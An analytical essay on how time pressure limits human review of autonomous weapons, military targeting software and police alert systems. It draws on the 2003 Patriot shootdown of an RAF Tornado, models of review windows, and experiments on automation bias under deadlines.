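# Time pressure as a limit on human review of autonomous weapons and policing systems

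## What it takes to review a machine's decision, and where time enters

Armed forces and police use machines that pick out targets, threats and suspects, and many rules for these machines rely on a person to check the output before anyone gets hurt. That person often has less time than the check needs.

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, the crew of a US Army Patriot missile battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters) was coming straight at them. They queried the track for the electronic reply that friendly aircraft give, but none came. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The track was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and the Patriot killed the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft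 Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A trained crew saw the machine's classification, ran the check they had and launched. The US investigation concluded that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). So a force can satisfy a rule that a person must approve each attack and still get very little from the approval. It is still unclear how useful approval is when the person has a minute, or a few seconds, or hundreds of cases to clear in a shift. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio,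 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

### Three kinds of machine

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters, which arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Whoever launches a Harpy accepts in advance that it will attack whichever radar it finds.

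A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions, which a person must accept or reject. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses one called Habsora ("the Gospel"). According to press investigations, the Israeli military has used it to list possible bombing targets in Gaza, which a team of specialists then approves or rejects.

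A police alert system notifies officers when it detects a face, weapon, gunshot or vehicle of interest. In live facial recognition, for example, software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to a likely match. The system uses no force itself and need not recommend a response, so an officer has to decide what the likely match justifies, often while the person is walking away.

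The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon would require a new definition. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

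### Approval, veto and what happens when nobody acts

Specialists sort these systems by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, nobody has either power once the machine is running. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. (A supervised weapon still counts as an autonomous weapon system, since it needs no further human action to attack.)

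The labels describe how a force uses a machine at least as much as what the machine can do. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and the drones can run a whole mission alone. In practice, though, the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, according to Just Security, which cites a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A weapon can also behave in more than one way within a single fight. When a Patriot battery engaged an Iraqi missile in 2003, its internal controls automatically launched two more missiles, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported.

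Approval and veto look nearly equivalent when there is plenty of time, because a careful person with an hour to spare will stop the same bad attacks either way. They differ when the review window is short. This window is the time between a machine's output reaching a person and the last moment at which that person can change the outcome. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes, the window is one minute, and the person refuses to act on a half-finished check. If the machine needs approval, it will not attack, even though the target may be a real incoming missile, whereas if the person can only veto, the attack will go ahead without a completed check.

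That is a good argument for preferring approval, but it assumes that a person who runs out of time does nothing. The Patriot crew were free to withhold their approval, but as far as they could tell, doing so might get them killed. An analyst with a queue to clear faces milder pressure to approve, because an undecided case stays in the queue. Either of them can always finish on time by approving without checking, and then the protective default never takes effect.

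Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, uses a finer scale than in, on and out of the loop. His paper for UN talks, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), adapts five levels from research on how people supervise machinery. The table below gives his verdict on each level and adds a column on inaction that follows from his definitions.

| Level | Division of labour | If the person does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
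|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | No attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | No attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto | Attack proceeds | Unacceptable |
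| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Attack proceeds | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 even though its default is safe, since no attack proceeds without a person's approval. He argues that people who approve a machine's suggestion stop looking for reasons against it, and he cites an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Even level 2 worries him if the program ranks its list, because a hurried person will tend to take whatever is at the top. He also objects that level 4's short veto window leaves no room for doubt, and that an attack which proceeds by default undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. His example of a fast veto going wrong is the Patriot's record in Iraq, including the shooting down of the Tornado. The example does not fit well, because on the British account the Patriot crew launched that missile themselves,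 which is closer to level 3.

The scale is also less precise about time than it looks. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworded level 4 as a weapon supervised by a human who can override its choices and abort the attack, leaving out the restricted time in the earlier definition. Under that wording, the level is the same whether the supervisor has ten minutes or two seconds. Level 3 never specified a time. The phrase "in the loop" is just as vague. Sharkey points out in *Losing control of our humanity*, written for the Catalan peace institute ICIP, that it could mean no more than pressing a button to start an attack.

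### The steps of a review

To review a machine's output, a person has to notice it, understand what it claims, check the claim against evidence from another source, decide, and still be able to act on the decision. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control largely overlap with these steps. He asks for awareness of the target area, the ability to react to changes since planning, active thought, enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a rapid means of calling off the attack. One missing step can make the whole review useless, as when a person reaches a sound judgement only after the missile has hit, or has a working abort button but no idea that anything is wrong.

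Of these steps, checking is likely to be the first that reviewers skip when time is short. It is slow, it often depends on other people or a second sensor, and nothing on the screen changes when someone skips it. Noticing is quick because the machine alerts reviewers to its output, and they still have to make some decision and press a key to close the case. With even less time, understanding shrinks to a glance at the label. In the shortest windows, reviewers only receive a notification and press a key, and if the window is shorter still, the key press comes too late.

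The Patriot crew did run a check, but getting no friendly reply added little evidence, because the Patriot's computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as hostile. The crew had limited access to better evidence from elsewhere. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British board of inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to identify the aircraft as friendly. More time would have helped them only if they had further evidence to examine, such as the aircraft's changing path.

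Sharkey explains the loss of checking through a common division in psychology between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. Amoroso and colleagues also use this division but concede that it simplifies. Deliberate reasoning needs attention and memory, and hurry disrupts it, so automatic reasoning takes over. Automatic reasoning suits tennis better than targeting, because people relying on it suppress doubt, invent intentions to fit fragments of information, favour whatever suggestion came first and ignore missing evidence. Sharkey imagines a man firing a rifle who looks like a fighter on the screen. A quick look around might reveal that he is shooting a wolf that is hunting his goats, but a person in a hurry skips that check.

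### Review before, during and after the action

Some of the review can happen outside the decision window. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The British board concluded that they should have been much tighter and matched to the known threat from Iraq. Someone could have set those tighter criteria before the war, without time pressure.

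US policy relies heavily on review in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the human judgment it requires is a broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The policy also requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must end the engagement or get further input from the operator, which opens a new window for review during the engagement.

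However, a review done in advance can be out of date by the time the weapon reaches its target. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, so the formation that a person approved as the target no longer exists. It is unclear under the Pentagon's definitions whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one.

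Reviewers have the most time and the best evidence after the action. The Tornado board had the accident data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, and it traced the missing reply to a fault in the aircraft's own equipment, most likely in the power supply. Such findings can improve later decisions, but they come too late to stop the missile. Police officers can still release a person they stopped on a false alert, although the stop itself may already have done harm.

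### Automation bias and meaningful human control

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. An officer who believes a wrong alert without checking it shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach. Time pressure makes this harder to judge, since evidence that takes two minutes to fetch is hardly available in a one-minute window. It is therefore hard to say whether the Patriot crew were biased, badly informed or simply following their training.

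Amoroso and colleagues point to an incentive that works in the same direction. Operators take the blame personally if they override the machine and get it wrong, but can blame the machine if they go along with it, and more time would not remove that incentive.

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have enough information, time and authority to be responsible for a use of force. States and campaigners disagree about exactly what this requires. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, treated it as an open question how far removed in time a human may be from the act. The US government instead refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and calls "appropriate" a flexible term. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a blog post hosted by the International Committee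 of the Red Cross, lists features that various organisations have proposed: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, accountability, and the ability to intervene in time. The post expresses doubt that weapons whose main attraction is speed can meet these requirements, citing Phalanx and SeaRAM, ship defences that detect, evaluate and respond within seconds.

Most of this debate concerns autonomous weapons, but Amoroso and colleagues extend the demand for human review to decision-support systems, where a human formally decides everything. Their reviewer must be able to assess whether the machine's inferences are true, form a considered judgement of its advice, foresee the effects of acting on it, and filter it. They give the human several jobs, including catching the machine's errors and answering for the outcome. A short window harms some of these jobs more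 than others. Someone with a few seconds per case will catch very few errors but, having signed off on the decision, will still have to answer for it.

### Inherent and induced time scarcity

Amoroso and colleagues also separate two reasons why a review window may be short. Inherent time scarcity comes from the threat itself, such as a missile that commanders cannot slow down. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Patriot crews in Iraq had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the short-range FROG-7, according to the Arms Control Association. Induced time scarcity comes from an organisation's choices, such as quotas, staffing or the pace of machine output. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of Gaza, where an intelligence source described checks of about 20 seconds per target.

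Amoroso and colleagues doubt the hope that faster AI processing of sensor data will give leaders longer to think in nuclear early warning, where the scarcity of time is inherent. A system with an excellent average record can still raise a rare false alarm, it may make mistakes that no human would make, and its workings are hard to inspect, so people have to spend time verifying its reports. If the AI saves four minutes and the extra verification takes five, leaders have one minute less. These numbers are only illustrative, and the paper measures neither quantity. Officers must verify warnings from existing sensors too, so only the additional checking counts against the AI. Where scarcity is induced, a fast machine helps create it by producing recommendations more quickly than the same staff can read them.

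A commander can relieve induced scarcity of time by slowing the queue or adding reviewers. Inherent scarcity leaves fewer options, mainly starting the review earlier and giving reviewers better information within the window. The US directive already allows for inherent scarcity. It exempts supervised autonomous weapons from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against time-critical or saturation attacks and target objects rather than people.

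Real cases mix inherent and induced time scarcity. A genuine anti-radiation missile would have left the Patriot crew very little time whatever anyone had planned. But the US Army had trained them to engage early, and the battery was operating before its communications equipment arrived, so the Army's choices reduced what the crew could do in the minute they had. Competition between armed forces makes the distinction harder still to draw. A commander who hurries because the enemy hurries will experience the pressure as inherent, though each side is inducing it in the other. A workable test is to ask what would happen if the force took longer. The scarcity is inherent if an incoming missile would land, and induced if the only result would be a shorter list of targets at the end of the day.

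## Calculating how much time a reviewer has

The time available for review depends on distance and speed for an incoming missile, and on the number of cases and colleagues for an analyst with a list of recommended targets. Simple formulas give the time in both situations, and a little more arithmetic shows roughly how much a check of a given length helps.

### One missile, then eight

For a single threat:

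window = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ speed − time used by sensors and interceptor

The minimum intercept range is the shortest distance at which destroying the missile still protects the ship. The last term covers the seconds the sensors take to establish a reliable track plus the interceptor's flight time to the meeting point.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a sea-skimming missile, which flies just above the waves, 25 km away. The crew must destroy it at least 2 km from the ship. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers the 23 km in between in about 77 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 26. Suppose also that the ship's systems need 10 seconds to react, a figure from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, and that an interceptor needs about three seconds to fly 2 km. The crew then have about 63 seconds to decide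 if the missile is the slower one, and about 12 if it is the faster one. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to about a fifth because the delays stay the same.

Even the 12 seconds assume that one shot is enough. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, a paper on the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, explain why it usually isn't. If each shot has a probability p of stopping a missile, and the ship has time for m shots at it, then:

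chance of stopping the missile = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If each shot has an 80% chance of stopping a missile (p = 0.8), two shots have a 96% chance and three have just over 99%. A ship under attack from n missiles has to stop every one, so its chance of escaping unhurt is the chance of stopping one missile, raised to the power of n. Against two missiles, that is 64% with one shot at each and 98% with three. The formula assumes that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. Prengaman and colleagues conclude that a ship typically needs three engagements per missile. In Boord and Hoffman's examples, the ship can fire again after five seconds, so the third shot comes ten seconds after the first, and the crew must decide ten seconds sooner than if they needed only one shot.

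An attacker can shrink the window further by sending a salvo. Boord and Hoffman's worst case for the defender's timeline is a raid in which missiles arrive together from different directions. If eight arrive at once and one person checks them in turn, that person has an eighth of the window for each missile. The table gives the results, and all of its figures are illustrative.

| | 300 m/s | 900 m/s |
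|---|---|---|
| Flight from 25 km to 2 km | 77 s | 26 s |
| Left for the crew after system reaction and interceptor flight | 63 s | 12 s |
| Left if the ship is to fire three shots | 53 s | 2 s |
| Left per missile in a salvo of eight, with one shot at each | 8 s | 1.5 s |

The last row is optimistic for the ship, because a launcher that fires every five seconds gets off only three shots in 12 seconds. Against eight fast missiles, it would run out of time even if the reviewer approved everything instantly. Missiles that follow one another along the same path are easier to review because each has its own review window. If the fast missiles came ten seconds apart, one person would have about ten seconds for each. The crew could also approve all eight as a group, which would give them the full 12 seconds to make one judgement instead of eight.

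### Windows in practice

Published figures for real threats are mostly near the fast end of the table. Prengaman and colleagues say a ship's radar can detect a sea-skimming missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), where it comes over the horizon. A supersonic missile travelling half a nautical mile per second would hit the ship 20 seconds later. They allow about 15 seconds for a manual decision. With the same 2 km minimum range, that leaves less than three seconds for the sensors and the interceptor together, and they conclude that a ship cannot have a person in the loop in this case.

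They offer no measurement for the 15 seconds, and they were arguing for an automated system. But officers who have since done the job report similar times. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that his crew could see anti-ship ballistic missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement one to two minutes out, and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. He therefore had at most a quarter of the warning time to decide. Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney put the whole process at 9 to 20 seconds, as Nieberg (2024) reported in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. Even a nine-second decision would leave Prengaman and colleagues' ship with less than the 10 seconds that Boord and Hoffman allow for system reaction alone.

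Robertson also said his crew had to establish in that time whether the missile was inbound, whether it was within reach of their weapons, and whether any sailors were out on deck. He said in Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment* that the crew relied on pre-planned responses. He did not list whether the target was friendly, the question that mattered most for the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado. An inbound ballistic missile in the Red Sea was very unlikely to be friendly, so the Carney's record provides little evidence about whether nine seconds is enough to distinguish an attacker from an ally or an airliner.

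Faster missiles leave less time for review. According to HigherGov's *Extending the Surveillance Horizon for Improved Ship Self-Defense Against Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, a 2021 US Navy call for research proposals, a low-flying hypersonic missile may spend only 10 seconds above the ship's radar horizon. Boord and Hoffman's system reaction time would use up all 10 seconds. The Navy wanted an airborne radar to detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon, and Inknowvation (2021) describes a design that might detect the missile 50 to 60 seconds before impact. Shortening the reaction time could not add as much. Nor could a taller mast, because a radar must be four times as high to double its range along the surface, and the height of a ship's mast is limited.

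On land, distances can be too short for better sensors to help. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres, at an average of 200 metres per second (again illustrative), arrives in half a second. *Collaborative Point Paper*, a document on protection systems for military vehicles, divides decisions between the vehicle's commander and the system according to the time available. The commander chooses a countermeasure against threats at medium or long range, but the system activates countermeasures automatically when necessary, mainly against high-velocity missiles and projectiles. It would also have to respond automatically to a grenade fired from 100 metres. People can usefully review that response only beforehand, when they decide when to switch the system on and what it may fire at.

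### A queue of cases

For an analyst clearing a list:

time per case = reviewers × hours ÷ cases

Ten analysts who work eight hours on 1,200 cases have four minutes for each. If new software doubles the number of cases, they have two. To get the four minutes back, their commander has to find ten more analysts or drop half the cases. The same formula gives the number of cases an analyst can review from the time spent on each. One analyst could review 180 targets an hour at the 20 seconds per target that a source reported from Gaza.

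Four minutes is an upper limit, because analysts take breaks, wait for replies from colleagues and get their cases in bursts. It is also an average, so analysts can spend longer on some cases than on others. If they clear 80% of the cases in a minute each, they have 16 minutes for each of the others. That is a sensible way to work if they can quickly tell which cases are easy. The danger is that a wrong recommendation that looks ordinary will also get only one minute.

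### What a check of a given length achieves

Suppose a machine makes N recommendations, of which a share e are wrong. Reviewers with time t per case catch a share c(t) of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject a share r(t) of the correct ones. Then:

wrong recommendations that pass = N × e × (1 − c(t))

correct recommendations rejected = N × (1 − e) × r(t)

In this example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong (an error rate of 10%) and 900 are correct. The values of c and r are invented.

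| Time per case | Errors caught, c | Wrong ones that pass | Correct ones rejected, r | Correct ones lost | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10% | 90 | 1% | 9 | 6 hours |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 50 | 6% | 54 | 33 hours |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 20 | 2% | 18 | 167 hours |

I̶n̶ the middle row, the reviewers lose more correct recommendations than they catch wrong ones.

The example assumes that two minutes is long enough for a reviewer to have doubts but too short to settle them. Whether the resulting rejections are worthwhile depends on the harm each mistake does. Rejecting 54 valid targets to avoid bombing 50 wrong buildings may well be worthwhile. But if the recommendations are warnings of incoming missiles, each of the 54 valid warnings rejected lets a missile through.

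The formulas also apply when an organisation uses a faster machine to review more cases with the same staff. The 167 hours that cover 1,000 cases at ten minutes each would cover 30,000 at 20 seconds each, but the number of wrong recommendations that pass would rise from 20 to 2,700. Output and total errors would both grow 30-fold, while uncaught errors would grow 135-fold because reviewers would catch a smaller share. To keep uncaught errors at 20, the machine's error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.07%.

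However, more time stops helping reviewers catch errors once they have looked at all the evidence available to them. The Patriot crew soon reached that point.

Where nobody has time to catch errors, designers can try to limit them in advance. Prengaman and colleagues list how often a ship's system may get each kind of action wrong. It may falsely recommend an engagement to a person once in x hours, where x is classified, but may automatically fire missiles at a false target only once in 100x hours. The person would have to catch 99% of the false recommendations to match the automatic rate. A hurried officer who approved everything could fire at false targets far more often than the ship would in its normal automatic mode. These are tolerated rates, so actual performance may differ.

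Officers still make choices in the automatic mode, but they make them before an attack. Whitely (2001) explains in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* that they enter the engagement rules in advance and can set criteria such as a minimum speed. They can also pick a "Sensitive" setting, which makes the system fire on weaker evidence, with a slightly higher chance of error.

### Why the tempo rises

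Armed forces keep shortening checks even though short checks let many errors through. One explanation comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned strategist. He described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients (makes sense of what it has seen), decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change, so the opponent keeps acting on out-of-date information.

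This gives each side a reason to cut its own checks. Suppose two tank crews spot each other at the same moment, and each needs ten seconds to confirm that the other is hostile and five to fire. A crew that skips the confirmation fires ten seconds sooner, so each crew is safer skipping it, whatever the other does. But if both skip it, neither gains a lead, and both will shoot at their own side more often. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines' "decisions are bad, but they're faster". Rodriguez quotes this question in introducing an interview with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

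Devitt (2023) reports in *Meaningful Human Command* that defence companies now advertise "kill chain acceleration", meaning a faster route from finding a target to attacking it. Devitt accepts that training can speed up practised responses to a point, but argues that nobody can speed up reflective reasoning in the same way. With practice, a crew should therefore catch a larger share of rehearsed errors in a few seconds, but practice probably helps much less with unfamiliar ones.

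Scharre worries more about machines on both sides reacting to each other. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he calls the possible result a "flash war", after the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets. Regulators can halt trading in a share, but no one has similar power over two opposing armies. For example, one side's drone might fire at what it classifies as an attacker. The other side's weapons would return fire, as their rules allow, and the first side's machines would then detect a real attack. If each exchange takes two seconds and a commander needs a minute to work out what is happening and call it off, 30 exchanges will take place before anyone intervenes.

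This argument from analogy holds only if both sides have weapons that can fire without approval, are within reach of each other, and can do more than defend. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles stops firing when the missiles stop. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law extends the worry to decision-support systems, where a person has to act on each recommendation. This slows the exchange down unless people approve whatever appears on the screen, which they are most likely to do when they think the enemy is about to fire.

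### When speed doesn't pay

Boyd's reasoning favours speed when the opponent can use the delay. That applies to a missile getting 900 metres closer every second, but not to a building that stays where it is. Suppose an air force takes 30 minutes to find a target, five to review it and 25 to get an aircraft there. Software that finds the target in one minute cuts the total from 60 minutes to 31. Cutting the review to 20 seconds would save less than five more minutes, and the air force could save nearly all of that time by reviewing the target while the aircraft is on its way. This works only if the crew can still call off the attack, and a target that is about to move may justify a faster review.

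Speed has drawbacks even in ship defence, where the case for it is strongest. When waves, land or weather produce many false detections, Prengaman and colleagues' system slows down some of its sensors to gather more evidence before it acts. They designed it this way partly because officers who see their ship respond to targets that don't exist lose confidence in the system and may stop using its automatic mode altogether, losing the speed it was built to provide.

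A hasty crew also wastes ammunition. By the time of the *60 Minutes* report, the Navy had fired about 100 of its standard surface-to-air missiles in the Red Sea, at up to $4 million each, according to Rev's transcript. Robertson pointed out that a ship's supply is limited, and said the Carney had been able to use its five-inch gun against some more predictable targets. An enemy can also exploit haste. Boord and Hoffman describe jammers that record a radar's pulse and send it back late, which makes extra missiles seem to follow the real one. A defender who fires at everything immediately will waste interceptors on these false targets.

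### Nuclear early warning

Nuclear early warning is where a few extra minutes might matter most. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI can provide them, and their argument comes down to a subtraction:

net time gained = earlier warning − extra checking

An excellent accuracy record wouldn't remove the need to check alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system examines its sensor data once an hour and raises a false alarm only once in 100,000 examinations. It will produce a false alarm about every 11 years. If a real attack came once in 1,000 years, there would be nearly 90 false alarms for each real one, and a system ten times better would still give about nine. These rates are invented, but at any plausible rates, the officer looking at an alarm should start by suspecting that it is false.

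Earlier warning also tends to rest on weaker evidence. In Prengaman and colleagues' ship system, one of the radars can start a track from a single detection. This produces a false track about once a day, and the software assigns a track higher confidence as more detections come in. Amoroso and colleagues mention that AI might also look for activity before a nuclear launch. That would give the longest warning, but preparations for an exercise could look much like preparations for an attack, and ruling out an exercise would take time.

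The argument works best against a system that only raises the alarm sooner. AI could also speed up the checking, for instance by comparing reports from independent sensors and finding an innocent explanation for a suspicious signal. Leaders would then get earlier warnings and be able to check them faster. But with so much at stake, they might not trust an AI that told them a signal was harmless, particularly if it couldn't explain why.

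How much those minutes matter depends on whether leaders have to decide before impact. A state that could still retaliate afterwards, for instance from submarines at sea, can wait to see whether the missiles are real, but one that expects to lose its weapons on the ground has to act on the warning.

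## Experiments on judging machine advice under time pressure

Experiments can measure how many errors a hurried reviewer catches. A typical experiment gives volunteers a simple task and advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong, then counts how often they follow the advice. Only a few experiments also compare volunteers who have a deadline with volunteers who don't, which is necessary to show the effect of the deadline itself.

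### The price of speed

People who work faster usually make more mistakes. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured this with 316 online volunteers, who prescribed medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. Some had no timer. Others had a 60-second timer for each alien that turned red at zero, but they could still answer after that. The best medicine scored full marks and an acceptable one scored half. Without AI help, volunteers who had no timer took 86 seconds per alien and averaged 66%. Those with the timer took 44 seconds and averaged 51%.

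Working faster doesn't always reduce accuracy. In a smaller experiment by the same team, 159 volunteers alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Those without AI help cut their time from 63 seconds to 41 when the timer appeared, and their score stayed at just under 60%. But volunteers tended to keep working at the faster pace after the timer disappeared, so the two kinds of block are hard to compare.

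According to earlier research summarised by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people facing a deadline concentrate on the information that seems most important and ignore some of the rest. They also tend to stick with one familiar method, even if it isn't the best. A reviewer short of time may therefore ignore the one detail that would reveal an error.

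### Following the machine more

Other volunteers in the larger alien experiment had help from an AI, which recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A volunteer who always followed it would have scored about 70%. In the table, "bad advice" means any recommendation other than the best medicine, and the arrows run from the results for volunteers without a timer to the results for those with one.

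| Help from the AI | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

When the advice was on screen from the start, volunteers with the timer took just over half as long and scored only three points lower. But they accepted 59% of the bad advice, compared with 41% without the timer. This is hard to see in the average score because people who accept advice quickly also accept the good advice. Had their job been to catch the machine's mistakes, the timer would have made them much worse at it, even though their overall results looked almost as good. The smaller experiment found only a rise from 51% to 56%, which could easily be chance.

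It can be sensible to follow a machine's advice more often under time pressure. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the person and the machine make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the one with the higher overall accuracy is more likely to be right. A deadline lowers the person's accuracy but not the machine's. For illustration, if the machine is right 70% of the time and an unhurried person 80%, the machine will be right in 37% of their disagreements, so the person should usually overrule it. If hurry cuts the person's accuracy to 60%, that figure rises to 61%. The alien puzzles followed the same pattern. The AI's lead over an unaided volunteer grew from about 4 points without a timer to about 19 with one.

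Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied the reliability of an automated aid and the time people had in a simulated search for targets from a drone. Time pressure made people depend on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes related work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Hurried people followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. The 2013 follow-up found that the benefit of time pressure was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

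These results are the strongest support for the view that hurried deference is harmless, because they show that a deadline can stop people from making good advice worse. However, a person who matches the aid's accuracy simply by complying with it adds no protection against the aid's errors, which is what rules on human approval are supposed to provide.

Mary Cummings, who researches how people work with automation, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that automation bias is a particular problem in military command, where people must search through many options under time pressure. Her missile-planning experiment with Boussemart and others at MIT produced milder results than this warning might suggest. Sixteen volunteers, mostly students, matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking for an automatic plan.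 The automatic plan always obeyed the basic rules but usually wasn't the best one available.

Each volunteer did one calm five-minute session and one that turned hectic. In the hectic session, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of calling for the automatic plan were twice as high in that session, but overall performance did not differ significantly between the two. With so few volunteers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate harm to performance. The new orders also required a second plan, so some of the extra calls may have come from the extra work. The automation never gave advice that broke the rules, so relying on it did not indicate automation bias.

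Several volunteers said later that they should have used the automatic plan after the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure can therefore also make people neglect a tool that would help them.

People also defer to machines when they have no deadline. Cummings cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which volunteers monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Of 40 volunteers, 39 followed incorrect instructions from an automated aid, even though they could have checked the instructions and other evidence contradicted them. More review time lets people check a machine's advice, but they may not do so.

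Habits formed under a deadline can also outlast it. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students searched for targets with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who learned to comply with the aid in a hurried session kept complying in a second session, even when they had more time to overrule it. Complying was a good strategy with such a reliable aid, but an analyst who has spent months clearing a long queue might keep the same habit when the queue shrinks or the software starts making more mistakes.

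### Answering before the machine

Deadlines can also make people follow a machine's advice less. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. Cutting the time for revision usually made people rely on the AI less, but cutting the time before their first answer had no consistent effect.

Psychologists have a plausible explanation for the difference, called anchoring. People often start from the first answer they meet and adjust away from it as they think. When time is short, they stop adjusting sooner, so they should stay close to the machine's answer if they saw it first, and close to their own if they had already committed to one. The alien experiment fits this only partly. Timed volunteers who answered first accepted 44% of the bad advice, well below the 59% among those who saw the advice immediately.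 But the timer still seemed to raise their figure slightly, from 36%, when anchoring should have lowered it.

The timed volunteers took an extra 14 seconds per puzzle when they answered before seeing the advice, and not everyone benefited. Swaroop and colleagues split people into those who accepted a lot of bad advice and those who accepted little. On hard puzzles, the first group scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately. The second group did about as well either way but was slower when answering first. The numbers are tentative because the analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to accept bad advice in the first half of a session did predict their behaviour in the second half.

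Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a very short look at images but unlimited time to reconsider their answers. They ran one experiment with 135 volunteers and another, online, with 423, all acting as drone operators. Each volunteer saw eight greyscale images in a row, for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking them as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the volunteer answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

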